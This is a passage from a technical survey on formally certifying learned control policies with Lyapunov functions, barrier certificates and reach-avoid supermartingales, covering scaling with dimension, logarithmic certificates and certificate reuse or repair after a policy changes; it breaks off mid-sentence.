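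The paper also proves that verifying such a certificate is co-NP-complete. A violating state is easy to confirm once found, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can establish that none exists. Even checking that the certificate is positive is this hard, so the difficulty does not come only from the dynamics. Faster hardware and better code help only by a constant factor. If each new state variable multiplies the work by 100, a 150-fold speed-up allows about one more variable in the same running time.

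### How far the proofs have reached

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on dimension from a single training method, which they applied to systems with two to twelve state variables. They used three kinds of check: a formal proof, a gradient search for violations, and simulation of random trajectories. The table shows the strongest check each system passed.

| System | State variables | Strongest result | Time for the formal proof |
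|---|---|---|---|
| Four systems, two of them with two input limits | 2 | Formal proof | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cartpole | 4 | Formal proof | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Formal proof for one set's invariance; failed search for the rest | 58 hours |
| Planar aircraft and ducted fan | 6 | Failed search | None |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Simulation | None |

The older solver dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours on the two-dimensional systems and returned no answer for cartpole. The new verifier was therefore a large improvement, but going from two state variables to four still made it about 20,000 times slower, or more than 140 times per added variable. If two more variables slowed it by the same amount again, a full proof for a six-dimensional system would take about 50 years. This estimate relies on two data points from different systems and could easily be wrong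 by a factor of a hundred, but it makes the lack of full proofs in the six-dimensional rows less surprising.

The 58-hour proof covers only a thin layer of states, where $V$ is between 0.2 and 0.20001. Since $V$ falls everywhere in that layer, any trajectory that starts with $V$ at or below 0.2 stays at or below 0.2. The proof does not show that these trajectories converge to the target. Covering even this thin layer took almost three times as long as the whole cartpole proof, which fits the earlier point about surfaces.

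For the twelve-dimensional quadrotor, a longer gradient search often still found counterexamples after prolonged training, so the certificate was not valid. The policy may well be good, because more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. If their starting states were independent samples from the certified set, this implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million would fail. The number of simulations needed for such a bound does not depend on the dimension, but the bound allows for a small region of failures, which a proof would rule out.

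Wei and colleagues got further by running their branch-and-bound verifier on a GPU, with certificate networks designed for it. The times below are averages over four random seeds for the decrease condition, measured on a desktop computer with their smallest certificate networks.

| System | State variables | Time to verify the decrease |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 seconds |
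| Cartpole | 4 | 13 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8.4 minutes |
| SCARA industrial robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours |

All four seeds passed on every system. Each pass proves that, under disturbances up to a known maximum size, every trajectory starting in the certified set ends up in a small neighbourhood of the target. As of late 2026, eight state variables seems to be about the limit for full stability proofs of jointly trained controllers and certificates.

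From cartpole to the robot arm, the time grew by a factor of about seven per state variable. At that rate, a twelve-dimensional system would take nearly three years. A factor of seven is far better than the factor of 140 above, but the two sets of results are hard to compare because the cartpole runs had different setups. The 21-hour run used an ordinary certificate network and a certified region chosen to be as large as possible, while the 13-second run used a smoother network and different limits.

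Wei and colleagues also ran other verifiers on their own networks. dReal did not finish the robot arm within 12 hours. alpha-beta-CROWN stopped with numerical or internal errors on the decrease condition for every system except the pendulum, which has the simplest dynamics, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast it could be. It did run on the positivity condition, taking 11 seconds for the robot arm, compared with 9 seconds for the new verifier.

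The certificate's depth and Lipschitz limit also affect the time. Going from two layers to four raised the cartpole time from 13 to 78 seconds, and halving the Lipschitz limit cut the robot arm time from 9.5 hours to 5.1. Some of the robot arm reduction may not be real, because the verifier works to a fixed accuracy, and the same error is larger relative to a flatter certificate. Wei and colleagues warn about this effect for much smaller limits.

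Ledesma Martin and Pauli also report that certificates with quadratic terms turn their mixed-integer linear problems into quadratic ones, which generally take longer to solve. Their November 2026 tests still use systems with two state variables.

A weaker kind of guarantee can be computed in much higher dimensions. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) computes sets that provably contain every state a system can reach, for systems with up to 72 dimensions. The method follows one set of starting states forward in time instead of dividing up the state space. It describes each set by a centre, one or two matrices and an error interval. For 72 dimensions, each matrix has 5,256 entries, while cutting every axis once would give about $5 \times 10^{21}$ boxes.

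The guarantee covers one small set of starting states over a limited time, and the computed sets tend to grow with each step as errors accumulate. A Lyapunov function or barrier certificate covers unlimited time and usually a much larger set of starting states, which is why it requires so much computation. For a robot that replans its path several times a second, the short-term guarantee may be more useful.

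### Why a higher probability needs a steeper certificate

For a reach-avoid supermartingale, the required probability $p$ adds a cost of its own, because $V$ has to climb from at most 1 on the initial states to the unsafe level. If an initial state and an unsafe state are a distance $d$ apart, the Lipschitz constant of $V$ must satisfy

$$L_V \ge \frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{1}{1-p} - 1\right).$$

At a distance of 0.5, this is 198 for $p = 0.99$ and about 2 million for $p = 0.999999$. Training cannot avoid it, because it follows from the definition.

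A steep certificate requires a fine grid even where $V$ is small. At an initial state outside the target, $V$ is at most 1 and its expected next value cannot be negative, so the expected decrease is at most 1. The grid check requires this decrease to exceed $\tau K$, where $K$ is proportional to $L_V$, so $\tau$ must be below $1/K$.

If the dynamics and the policy both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the version of the check in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* has $K = 2L_V$. For a two-dimensional square of initial states with side 0.2, the check then requires at least 6,400 cells for $p = 0.99$ and at least $6 \times 10^{11}$ for $p = 0.999999$. Splitting cells adaptively does not help, because $K$ is the same for every cell.

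### Training the logarithm instead

The paper's remedy is to train a network $W$ that represents the logarithm of a RASM. The conditions become:

- Initial: $W(x) \le 0$ for every initial state.
- Safety: $W(x) \ge \log\frac{1}{1-p}$ for every unsafe state.
- Expected decrease: there is an $\epsilon > 0$ such that $\log \mathbb{E}_w\big[e^{W(f(x,\pi(x),w))}\big] \le W(x) - \epsilon$ for every state outside the target with $W(x) < \log\frac{1}{1-p}$.

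If $W$ meets these conditions, $e^{W}$ is an ordinary RASM, so the guarantee is the same. The minimum Lipschitz constant, though, is now $\frac{1}{d}\log\frac{1}{1-p}$.

| Required probability | Minimum for a RASM, $d = 0.5$ | Minimum for its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 198 | 9 |
| 0.9999 | 19,998 | 18 |
| 0.999999 | 1,999,998 | 28 |

Each extra nine used to multiply the minimum by about ten, and now it adds 4.6.

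The paper shows that the verifier can work with the logarithm $W$ throughout. Converting $W$ back into $e^W$ before checking it would remove most of the benefit, because $e^W$ is as steep as ever. Moving from a grid point to another state in its cell raises $W$ at the next state by at most $\tau K$, for every draw of the noise. The average of $e^W$ therefore rises by a factor of at most $e^{\tau K}$, and its logarithm by at most $\tau K$. The check therefore covers the whole cell if the logarithm of the average at the grid point is more than $\tau K$ below the lowest value of $W$ in the cell. The allowance for gaps between grid points is now a percentage of the certificate's value, so it shrinks where the certificate is small.

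The paper gives an example with $p = 0.9999$ and a cell where $W$ is 5, so that $e^W$ is about 148. With $K = 20$ and $\tau = 0.001$, the logarithmic check accepts the cell if the average next value of $e^W$ is below 145.5. A check on $e^W$ itself would have to use a constant of 200,000. It would subtract 200 from 148 and could never accept the cell. To reach the same threshold of 145.5, it would need a grid 68 times finer along each axis, which means about 4,600 times as many cells in two dimensions and 314,000 times as many in three. (The printed example gives 20 as the larger of the two constants, but its results only follow if 20 is $K$.)

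The logarithm makes the decrease condition harder to meet when the noise is strong. Suppose $W$ rises by 2 with probability 0.1 and falls by 0.5 otherwise. Then $W$ falls by 0.25 on average, but the average of $e^W$ rises by 28%, so the condition fails. According to the paper, the lower threshold on the unsafe set outweighs this effect in practice.

These minimums apply to the true Lipschitz constant, but the verifier has to use an upper bound on it. The weighted norms and the treatment of ReLUs described earlier tighten that bound by a factor of 2.5 in the small example network. If $K$ falls by the same factor, the number of cells falls by a factor of about 6 in two dimensions and 16 in three.

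### Tests up to 99.9999%

The paper tests the two improvements separately and together. Each test starts from a policy trained with PPO for under 30 seconds, then runs the loop with ten random seeds and a limit of 30 minutes. A test counts as failed if three or more seeds time out. These are the average times in seconds on the noisy pendulum:

| Required probability | Both improvements | Logarithm only | Tighter bounds only | Neither |
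|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 77 | 226 | 108 | 721 |
| 0.9 | 71 | 229 | 191 | Failed |
| 0.99 | 85 | 216 | Failed | Failed |
| 0.9999 | 107 | 239 | Failed | Failed |
| 0.999999 | 137 | 218 | Failed | Failed |

With the logarithm, the time hardly depends on the required probability. The method fails above 90% without it, even with the tighter bounds. The tighter bounds mostly save a constant factor, but on a linear system with a harder layout of unsafe states, the logarithm alone failed from 99.9% upwards, while the logarithm and tighter bounds together reached 99.9999% in about three minutes. The combination reached 99.9999% on all four two-dimensional tasks.

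The baseline with neither improvement is the researchers' own version of the original RASM method. They describe this version as generally competitive with the published results. It proved a probability of 99.9% on the easier linear system in about 12 minutes, so older methods could sometimes prove high probabilities on easy tasks.

Adding state variables made the problem much harder than raising the required probability did. With three state variables, the full method reached 99.9999% on a triple integrator in about 7.5 minutes, but on a planar robot it reached 99.99% and failed at 99.9999%. With four, it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes for only five of the ten seeds, in experiments the paper calls preliminary. On these small systems, the logarithm has largely removed the extra computation needed for a high probability, but it has not changed how the number of cells grows with dimension.

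The starting policy also affects the time. The PPO policies in these tests were pretrained with a penalty on steepness. When the researchers used four other reinforcement learning algorithms without that penalty, the average time for the easier linear system at 99.9999% rose from 42 seconds with PPO to between 55 and 338 seconds, depending on the algorithm, the length of pretraining and the loss settings. On the pendulum, some of these policies failed under one loss setting and passed under another, and the researchers found it difficult to choose settings that worked for every task.

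### Dividing a long task into subtasks

A long task can be too hard to learn and certify in one piece even when it has few state variables. For example, a robot may have to pass through several rooms in order, with different obstacles in each. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) divides such a task into reach-avoid subtasks and trains a separate policy and RASM for each.

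The user writes the task in a specification language called SPECTRL, which can express "first do this, then that" and "do either this or that". An existing procedure turns the specification into a graph without cycles. Each node is a region of states, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to the next while staying safe. Any path from the first node to the last completes the task. The algorithm works forward through the graph and trains a policy for an edge only when it needs one, which avoids certifying subtasks that don't matter to the overall result. The final controller follows one edge's policy until the system reaches the next region, then switches to the next edge's policy.

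If a path has $k$ edges with guarantees $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the whole task succeeds with probability at least

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k.$$

This doesn't assume that failures are independent, because each RASM's probability guarantee holds from every state in its starting region, including whichever one the previous policy reached.

Because the subtasks' probabilities are multiplied, ten subtasks guaranteed at 90% each give only about 35% overall. A 90% overall guarantee requires about 98.95% for each subtask, which raises the level that each ordinary RASM must reach in unsafe states from 10 to 95. The minimum steepness therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of subtasks. For a logarithmic RASM, the required level would rise only from 2.3 to 4.6.

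Žikelić and colleagues reduce this loss by deriving a tighter bound on the failure probability from a RASM. An ordinary RASM $V$ falls by at least $\epsilon$ on average wherever its value is at most the unsafe level $\lambda$. In that range, $V - \epsilon$ is at most $\gamma V$, where $\gamma = 1 - \epsilon/\lambda$, so $V$ also shrinks on average by at least a fixed proportion. If the state can move only a limited distance in one step, $V$ needs at least some number $N$ of steps to climb from 1 to $\lambda$. After $N$ steps, its average value is at most $\gamma^N$, and applying the maximal inequality from then on gives a failure probability of at most $\gamma^N/\lambda$ instead of $1/\lambda$.

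Suppose $\lambda = 10$, and $V$ shrinks by 2% per step on average and changes by at most 0.3 in any step. $V$ then takes at least 30 steps to climb from 1 to 10. Since $0.98^{30}$ is about 0.55, the guaranteed probability rises from 90% to 94.5% with the same certificate. Over ten subtasks, the product rises from 35% to 57%. The gain is small if the system can jump from a safe state to an unsafe one in a few steps.

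The benchmark was Stochastic Nine Rooms, in which an agent moves through nine connected rooms under random disturbances. Training a single policy for the complete task failed. The compositional method, limited to four hours per subtask, solved complex tasks with formal guarantees. This result supports the compositional approach, but it comes from one environment, built by adding noise to an earlier benchmark, so it doesn't show how widely the approach applies.

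The total computation this approach needs grows in proportion to the number of subtasks the algorithm trains, which is slow compared with how it grows with dimension. But each subtask still involves every state variable of the system. If a drone has twelve state variables, each leg of its route involves all twelve, so dividing the route into shorter legs does not make any single leg possible to verify.

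## What survives when the policy changes

Engineers often change a controller after proving something about it. They may train it on new data, tune it to use less energy or adapt it to another task. Each change produces a new closed loop that the original proof does not cover, although parts of that proof may still hold.

Three of the four RASM conditions (nonnegativity, the initial condition and the safety condition) constrain only the values of $V$. If the certificate, the sets and the required probability stay the same, these three hold under any policy. Only the expected decrease condition contains $\pi(x)$ and needs a new proof. Similarly, the positivity of a Lyapunov function and the initial and separation conditions of a barrier certificate still hold when the policy changes. The decrease or non-increase condition must be proved again, as must the requirement that the next state stays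 inside the verified box.

The verifier that Žikelić and colleagues built checks each condition separately, so when the policy changes it could keep its results for the initial and unsafe sets, the Lipschitz constant $L_V$, and the list of grid points where $V$ is below the unsafe level. It would have to recompute $L_\pi$. A steeper policy raises the margin $\tau K$, so the decrease check may need a finer grid even if the expected fall in $V$ is as large as before. Most of the reusable results take little compute to produce, because only the decrease check has to bound an average over the noise. Reusing them therefore saves less than not having to train a new certificate.

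### A failed certificate and an unsafe policy

A new policy may be safe even if the old certificate fails under it. The one-dimensional training example ended with $k_2 = 0.8$ and a certificate equal to $x$ at positive states and $0.9|x|$ at negative ones. The table shows one step from $x = -1$ for several values of $k_2$. The results scale proportionally for every other negative state.

| $k_2$ | Next state | $V$ moves from 0.9 to | Certificate | Closed loop |
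|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.63 | Valid | Converges |
| 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.81 | Valid | Converges |
| 0.4 | −1.1 | 0.99 | Fails | Diverges |
| 2.45 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Fails | Converges |

Lowering $k_2$ to 0.6 keeps the certificate valid, but lowering it to 0.4 makes both the certificate and the policy fail. At $k_2 = 2.45$ the policy still works, because the state jumps past zero to 0.95 and then halves at every step, but the certificate fails because $V$ rises during the jump. Raising the certificate's slope at negative states from 0.9 to 1 would make it valid again.

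A certificate can also remain valid after a change that makes the controller worse. Reducing $k_2$ from 0.8 to 0.6 means that a negative state's distance from zero takes 44 steps instead of 13 to fall below 1% of its original value. The proof of convergence still holds, but the proved rate of decrease $\kappa$ drops from 0.3 to 0.1.

### How much change the margin can absorb

If the new policy is close enough to the old one, the decrease condition survives without a new check. Suppose the old pair has an expected decrease of at least $\epsilon$, and the new action differs from the old one by at most $\delta$ at every state where the condition applies. Let $L_f$ be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the action alone. Then:

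1. For the same draw of the noise, the next state moves by at most $L_f\delta$.
2. The value of $V$ at the next state therefore rises by at most $L_V L_f \delta$.
3. This holds for every draw, so the average next value also rises by at most $L_V L_f \delta$.

The expected decrease under the new policy is at least

$$\epsilon' = \epsilon - L_V L_f \delta,$$

which is positive whenever

$$\delta < \frac{\epsilon}{L_V L_f}.$$

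With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $L_V = 10$ and $L_f = 1$, $\delta$ must be below 0.01. A change of 0.005 would halve the margin, which would double $V(x_0)/\epsilon$, the bound on the average time until the process stops. The guaranteed probability would stay the same, because it depends only on the values of $V$ on the initial and unsafe sets.

The same calculation applies to small errors in the model. *Featurized Occupation Measures for Structured Global Search in Numerical Optimal Control* (2026) shows for continuous-time systems that if the dynamics change by at most $\delta_f$, the error of a reused certificate grows by at most $\delta_f$ times the certificate's steepest slope.

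This tolerance is often much smaller than the true one, because the calculation assumes that every change of action pushes the state straight uphill on $V$. In the one-dimensional example, $L_V$ and $L_f$ are both 1, and $V$ falls by $0.27|x|$ at negative states. The formula therefore allows $k_2$ to change by less than 0.27, which gives a range of about 0.53 to 1.07, while the certificate is valid from 0.5 to 2.4. The formula is nearly exact for decreases in $k_2$, which do move the state uphill, but far too strict for increases.

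The verifier's loose bounds reduce the tolerance further. In the earlier grid example, the check guaranteed a fall of only 0.04 when the true fall was at least 0.2, so someone relying on the check would allow action changes only a fifth as large as the certificate can tolerate. A finer grid would recover most of the difference.

A high required probability also leaves less room for the policy to change, since it makes $V$ steeper. On the noisy pendulum, a RASM for $p = 0.9999$ needs a slope of at least 33,330 somewhere. With $L_f = 1$ and $\epsilon$ at most 1 (which must hold if some initial state lies outside the target), the formula allows a change of at most 0.00003. A certificate trained as a logarithm can tolerate a larger change. The same argument applies with the fall and the slope both measured on the logarithm, where the minimum slope is only about 31, so a fall of 0.1 could allow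 a change of up to about 0.003.

For stability at a single point, unlike for RASMs, no fixed $\delta$ is small enough, because the fall in $V$ shrinks to zero near the equilibrium. In the example, the state halves at each step when it is positive. If the new policy adds a constant 0.05 to the action, the system settles at 0.1 instead of zero. The same limit applies to neural networks that imitate a predictive controller, which plans ahead by optimisation. For linear systems, *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) proves that a small enough worst-case error in the action keeps the system within its constraints and close to the target. Convergence to the exact point also requires the error to have a small Lipschitz constant, so that the error fades as the state approaches the target. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer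 Programming* (2022) measured this constant and found it generally orders of magnitude too large, even where the error itself was small enough.

To use the tolerance, a designer needs a proved bound on $\delta$, and comparing the two policies at sampled states does not prove one. Bounding the difference between two networks over a region still requires verification, but that verification does not involve the dynamics or the noise. A designer can also fix the tolerance first and train the network to meet it. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the network's Lipschitz constant to guarantee a prescribed error bound, and the network then inherits the safety and stability guarantees of the controller it imitates.

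### Changes that affect only one region

A large change may still preserve part of the guarantee if it affects only some states. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, study a system whose dynamics have changed in a known region, in an unknown way. Their example is a warehouse robot that finds water spilled in one room. They keep the policy and the certificate and ask what probability the certificate still proves. If $m$ is the lowest value of $V$ in the affected region, the answer is

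$$p' = \min\Big(p,\; 1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big),$$

and if $m$ is below 1, the certificate proves nothing.

Suppose $p = 0.9$ and $m = 4$. The new probability is $1 - \frac14 = 75\%$, which corresponds to an unsafe level of 4 instead of 10. The initial condition has not changed, and $V$ is at least 10 on the unsafe set, so it is also at least 4 there. Outside the affected region, the next state has the same distribution as before, so $V$ still falls on average, even if the next state lies inside the region, because the condition covers only one step. Inside the region, $V$ is at least 4, and the decrease condition no longer applies because every visit to the region is already counted as a failure.

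If $m$ were 10 or more, the full 90% would survive. No general rule could reclaim more from the same certificate, because the unknown change might freeze the system wherever it enters the region. $V$ would not fall there, so the lowest value in the region would have to be at or above the unsafe level. (This argument assumes that the region does not overlap the target, where the decrease condition never applied.)

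The theorem concerns changed dynamics, but it also covers a policy change within a region $R$. Suppose the new policy $\pi'$ differs from $\pi$ only at states in $R$. Define new dynamics that ignore the action in $R$ and apply $\pi'$ instead:

$$\tilde f(x,u,w) = \begin{cases} f(x,\pi'(x),w) & \text{if } x \in R \\ f(x,u,w) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The old policy under $\tilde f$ produces the same closed loop as the new policy under $f$. Since $\tilde f$ differs from $f$ only in $R$, the theorem applies with $R$ as the affected region.

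Ordinary training rarely produces such a change, because a gradient step changes weights that affect the action in almost every state. It happens when a designer switches to a different controller in part of the state space or replaces the policy for one part of a task. The new behaviour is then known, but the formula doesn't use it, so rechecking the decrease condition inside $R$ may prove a higher probability.

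By the same reasoning, part of the guarantee can survive a failed recheck. If the decrease condition fails under the new policy only in cells where $V$ is at least $m$, the old certificate still proves a probability of at least $\min(p, 1-\frac1m)$. Nobody has to specify the region in advance. For a Lyapunov function, the equivalent is to lower the level $\rho$ until the sublevel set excludes the failures. In the toy system with $V(x) = x^2$, if the policy changes only where $|x| \ge 0.7$, the proof still holds for every start with $|x| < 0.7$.

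### The nine-rooms experiment

Lutz and colleagues tested the method on Stochastic Nine Rooms, the benchmark from the previous section on dividing long tasks. They trained policies and certificates for nine subtasks, each leading from one room to a neighbouring one, and then declared the dynamics unknown in one of seven rooms. They ran the resulting 63 cases with five random seeds. The comparison methods treated the affected room as unsafe and assumed the robot would freeze there.

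| Method | Average time | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Read the new probability off the old certificate | 0.33 seconds | 59% |
| Recheck the old certificate at that probability | 9.2 seconds | 59% |
| Search again, starting from the old certificate | 192 seconds | 62% |
| Search again from scratch | 919 seconds | 51% |

The new method was about 2,800 times faster than recertification from scratch, and it proved a higher probability on average. It only has to bound $V$ from below over one room, which interval arithmetic does without using the dynamics. Much of the speedup comes from keeping the old certificate. Rechecking it in full was already 100 times faster than starting over, although the search from scratch also had to find a suitable probability. Bounding $V$ instead of rechecking the certificate was about 28 times faster again.

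The quality of the old certificate limits what the method can recover. In one case, a robot has to move from room 4 to room 5, with a certified probability of 88%. When an obstacle appears in room 2, the certified probability drops to 70%, even though the obstacle does not interfere with the route. The certificate has values as low as about 3.3 in room 2 because nothing in training pushed them above the unsafe level of 8.3. Retraining can raise such values, which probably explains why searching again from the old certificate gave a slightly better average.

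For a long task, the robot can also take another route. Lutz and colleagues recalculate the probability of every subtask and use a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the route with the highest product of these probabilities. In their example, water in room 2 reduces the guarantee for the original route to zero, but a route through rooms 3, 4 and 7 still has a guarantee of about 34% without retraining. Across the seven affected rooms, the average guarantee for the full task was 38% with this method, compared with 42% when searching again from the old certificates and 20% when searching from scratch. The guarantee was only 24% when the affected room was next to the target, because every route then depended on a certificate with low values in that room. These results come from one benchmark with two state variables. In higher dimensions, a tight lower bound on $V$ over a large region would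 be harder to compute.

### Updating the policy under a fixed certificate

A learner can keep the certificate fixed and accept only policy updates that the certificate still covers. Research on safe reinforcement learning took this approach before the first neural policy-certificate pairs. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) starts with a Lyapunov function $V$ and a policy that works near the equilibrium. At each point of a grid, the method determines which actions lower $V$ by more than the grid margin, after allowing for uncertainty in a learned model of the dynamics. Any sufficiently smooth policy that chooses only such actions throughout a sublevel set of $V$ is stable there, with high probability.

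Finding the best such policy exactly is intractable, so in practice they penalize violations during training and then compute the trained policy's certified region. If the region has shrunk, they can return to the previous policy, which is still safe. On a simulated pendulum, the certified region grew and control improved after 50 measurements, and the pendulum never fell. The confidence intervals in that experiment held for each state separately, not for all states at once, so the guarantee was weaker than the theorem's.

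How much freedom the policy has depends on which certificate the designer fixes. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the expected total of a safety cost $d(x)$ to a budget $d_0$. They use a function $L$ for which a known baseline policy satisfies

$$d(x) + \mathbb{E}[L(x')] \le L(x), \qquad L(x_0) \le d_0,$$

where $x'$ is the next state. Any other policy that satisfies the same inequality at every state also stays within the budget, because its expected total cost is at most $L(x_0)$.

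Suppose the budget is 10 and the baseline has an expected cost of 4 over an average of 20 steps. If $L$ is the baseline's expected remaining cost, every policy it admits costs at most 4, so at least 6 units of the budget go unused. Chow and colleagues therefore add an allowance to $L$. Spread evenly, it comes to $6/20 = 0.3$ per step, which raises $L(x_0)$ to 10 and admits more policies. They prove that a suitable $L$ admits an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to optimal, but note that this is hard to check. Their follow-up, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), adapts the idea to neural policies with continuous actions. It corrects either the weights or the action at each update, and guarantees that the policy nearly satisfies the constraint.

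*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) adds a neural network to a simple backup controller that has a known Lyapunov function. The network outputs zero at first, so training starts from the backup's behaviour. Every update must preserve a fixed share of the backup's decrease in $V$. In the one-dimensional example, preserving a third of the original decrease would mean keeping $0.09|x|$, so $k_2$ could drop no lower than 0.6. If a gradient step would violate this requirement, the method replaces it with the nearest step that it estimates to be safe.

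In a test on a system with two state variables, the network was trained to imitate a deliberately harmful expert. The learned policy moved towards the expert's behaviour but still stabilised the states that the backup could, while the expert failed on many of them. The method checks the decrease condition only on a finite set of simulated runs, so the stability theorem applies only if the condition also holds at the states between them.

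A verifier can instead certify many policies at once. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) treats each weight of the policy network as an interval and uses bound propagation to find a large box of weights in which every policy acts safely. It builds on *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), which computes such boxes for neural networks in general. During later training, the learner clips the weights back into the box after each step, so no update needs its own safety check. The proof requires finitely many states and actions and a list of the unsafe actions in each state. It uses no Lyapunov function or RASM, and it covers safety only on the original task.

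In a small grid world with holes in the ice, policies were trained on one layout and then adapted to another. After unrestricted adaptation, 10% of runs on the original layout were still safe, compared with 60% under a penalty for changing important weights and 100% under clipping. All three methods solved the new layout every time. On larger grids, clipping kept the policies safe on the original task, but at the largest size, 8 by 8, they performed slightly worse on the new one.

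These results suggest that keeping the certificate fixed has little downside when the new task needs only modest changes. But neither Cao and colleagues nor Anisimov and colleagues tested a large physical system, and Cao and colleagues name conservativeness as a main limitation of their method. Even with a fixed certificate, each policy update needs another decrease check unless the verifier has certified a whole set of policies in advance. That check is the part of verification whose computation grows fastest with dimension.

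A more basic restriction is that the learner can adopt only policies that the old certificate can prove safe, however good the others are. The two linear policies from the section on termination are an example. The first policy's certificate is $x_1^2 + 20x_2^2$. The second policy moves the state $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 4)$, which raises the value of this certificate from 1 to 320. A learner that keeps the first certificate would therefore reject the second policy, although it brings every state to zero just as quickly. To adopt the second policy, the learner needs to replace or repair the certificate. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) tries to repair the certificate in stages, starting with only its last layer.

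## The cost of re-running the loop or repairing the pair

After a policy changes, there are four ways to get a valid pair again. Each keeps less of the earlier work than the one before it, and usually takes longer:

1. Keep the certificate and recheck the decrease condition.
2. Keep the new policy and retrain the certificate from its old weights.
3. Retrain both networks from their old weights.
4. Start again.

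In the one-dimensional example, changing the policy's weight $k_2$ from 0.8 to 0.6 requires only rechecking the certificate. Changing it to 2.45 requires a new certificate, and changing it to 0.4 requires a different policy. The recheck fails in both of the last two cases, but simulating a few runs usually shows which one it is.

The nine-rooms experiment by Lutz and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much work re-running the loop takes compared with repairing the pair, although the experiment changed the dynamics, not the policy.

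| Option | Time for one change | Time for 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck the old certificate | 9.2 seconds | 2.6 hours |
| Search again from the old certificate | 192 seconds | 2.2 days |
| Search again from scratch | 919 seconds | 10.6 days |

An option that takes less compute is worth trying first if it succeeds often enough to make up for the compute lost when it fails. Given these compute requirements, a recheck is worth trying if it passes more than one time in a hundred, and a search from the old certificate if it succeeds more than about one time in five.

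On harder systems, the recheck can take up most of the total time. For the planar quadrotor that Yang and colleagues trained, a recheck would take about 90% as long as starting again. Keeping the old certificate saves little time in that case unless the verifier can also reuse some of its earlier work.

### A policy that keeps learning

If each recertification takes 15 minutes, recertifying after each of 1,000 policy updates would take more than ten days. Fifteen minutes is realistic for a small system, and 1,000 updates is a modest number for reinforcement learning. By comparison, all of PPO pretraining took less than 30 seconds in the tests of logarithmic certificates.

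The updates therefore have to be batched. The last certified pair stays in use while the learner keeps training a copy of the policy and the verifier checks a snapshot of that copy. If the snapshot passes, it and its certificate replace the pair in use. If it fails, the old pair can stay in use because its proof still holds. Certifying every hundredth update would take 2.5 hours instead of ten days. If the verifier takes a new snapshot as soon as it finishes the last one, and every snapshot passes, the policy in use is always between 15 and 30 minutes behind the learner.

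Larger batches mean fewer checks, but the policy changes more between them, so the old certificate is more likely to fail. One way to choose the batch size is to use the small-change tolerance from the previous section. If the tolerance is 0.01 and each update provably changes the action by at most 0.0001 at any state, 99 updates need no recheck.

Batching also affects where the training data come from, because PPO learns from data that the current policy collects. On a physical machine, this would mean running a policy before it is certified. Training in simulation avoids this, as does using an algorithm that can learn from the certified policy's data.

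### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

A repair can take much less computation than starting again if only a small part of the state space needs it. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues consider a noiseless system with a verified policy and barrier certificate $B$. When a new obstacle appears, the policy may steer into it, and $B$ may not be positive there, although the separation condition requires it to be.

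The method draws a box around the obstacle, by default five times as wide as the obstacle along each axis. It keeps the old policy and certificate unchanged outside the box and searches for a local certificate $B_{\text{new}}$ inside it in three stages.

The first stage changes only the certificate's last layer. The output of a network with a linear last layer is $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the output of the hidden layers and $w$ holds the last layer's weights. If the hidden layers and the policy stay fixed, then $\phi$ is a known vector at every grid point $x$ and at its successor $x'$. The barrier conditions become linear inequalities in $w$:

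- Entry: $w \cdot \phi(x) \le -\delta_1$ where trajectories enter the box.
- Separation: $w \cdot \phi(x) \ge \beta + \delta_2$ on the obstacle.
- Step: $w \cdot \big(\phi(x') - \lambda'\phi(x)\big) \le -\delta_3$ throughout the box.

The margins $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$ come from Lipschitz constants and cover the gaps between grid points. The constant $\beta$ is a small positive number. The factor $\lambda'$ lies between 0 and 1, so if a state's value is at most zero, its successor's value is too. An affine map stretches and shifts the new box onto the region for which $\phi$ was trained, so the old hidden layers remain useful.

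A linear program then adds a nonnegative slack to each inequality and minimises the total slack. If the minimum is zero, the local certificate is valid. If it is positive, no last layer of the allowed size meets all the inequalities with this policy and grid.

If the first stage fails, the second changes the policy's weights by gradient descent to reduce the total slack, solving the linear program again after each step. If this takes too long, the third stage trains a new policy and a new certificate, but only inside the box.

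### Joining the proofs at the boundary

Two certificates that are each valid in their own region do not together form a proof, because trajectories cross between the regions. If the local policy steers a robot out of the box to a state where $B$ is positive, the old certificate does not guarantee anything about what happens next, because its induction must start from a state where $B \le 0$.

For safety, it is enough that $B_{\text{new}} \le 0$ at every state where a trajectory enters the box and $B \le 0$ at every state where a trajectory leaves it. The induction can then switch from one certificate to the other at each crossing.

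Lv and colleagues check a stronger condition. They join the two certificates into one function, equal to $B$ outside the box and $\alpha B_{\text{new}}$ inside it for some positive $\alpha$, and require this function to obey the step condition across the boundary too. For a step from $x$ to $x'$, this means

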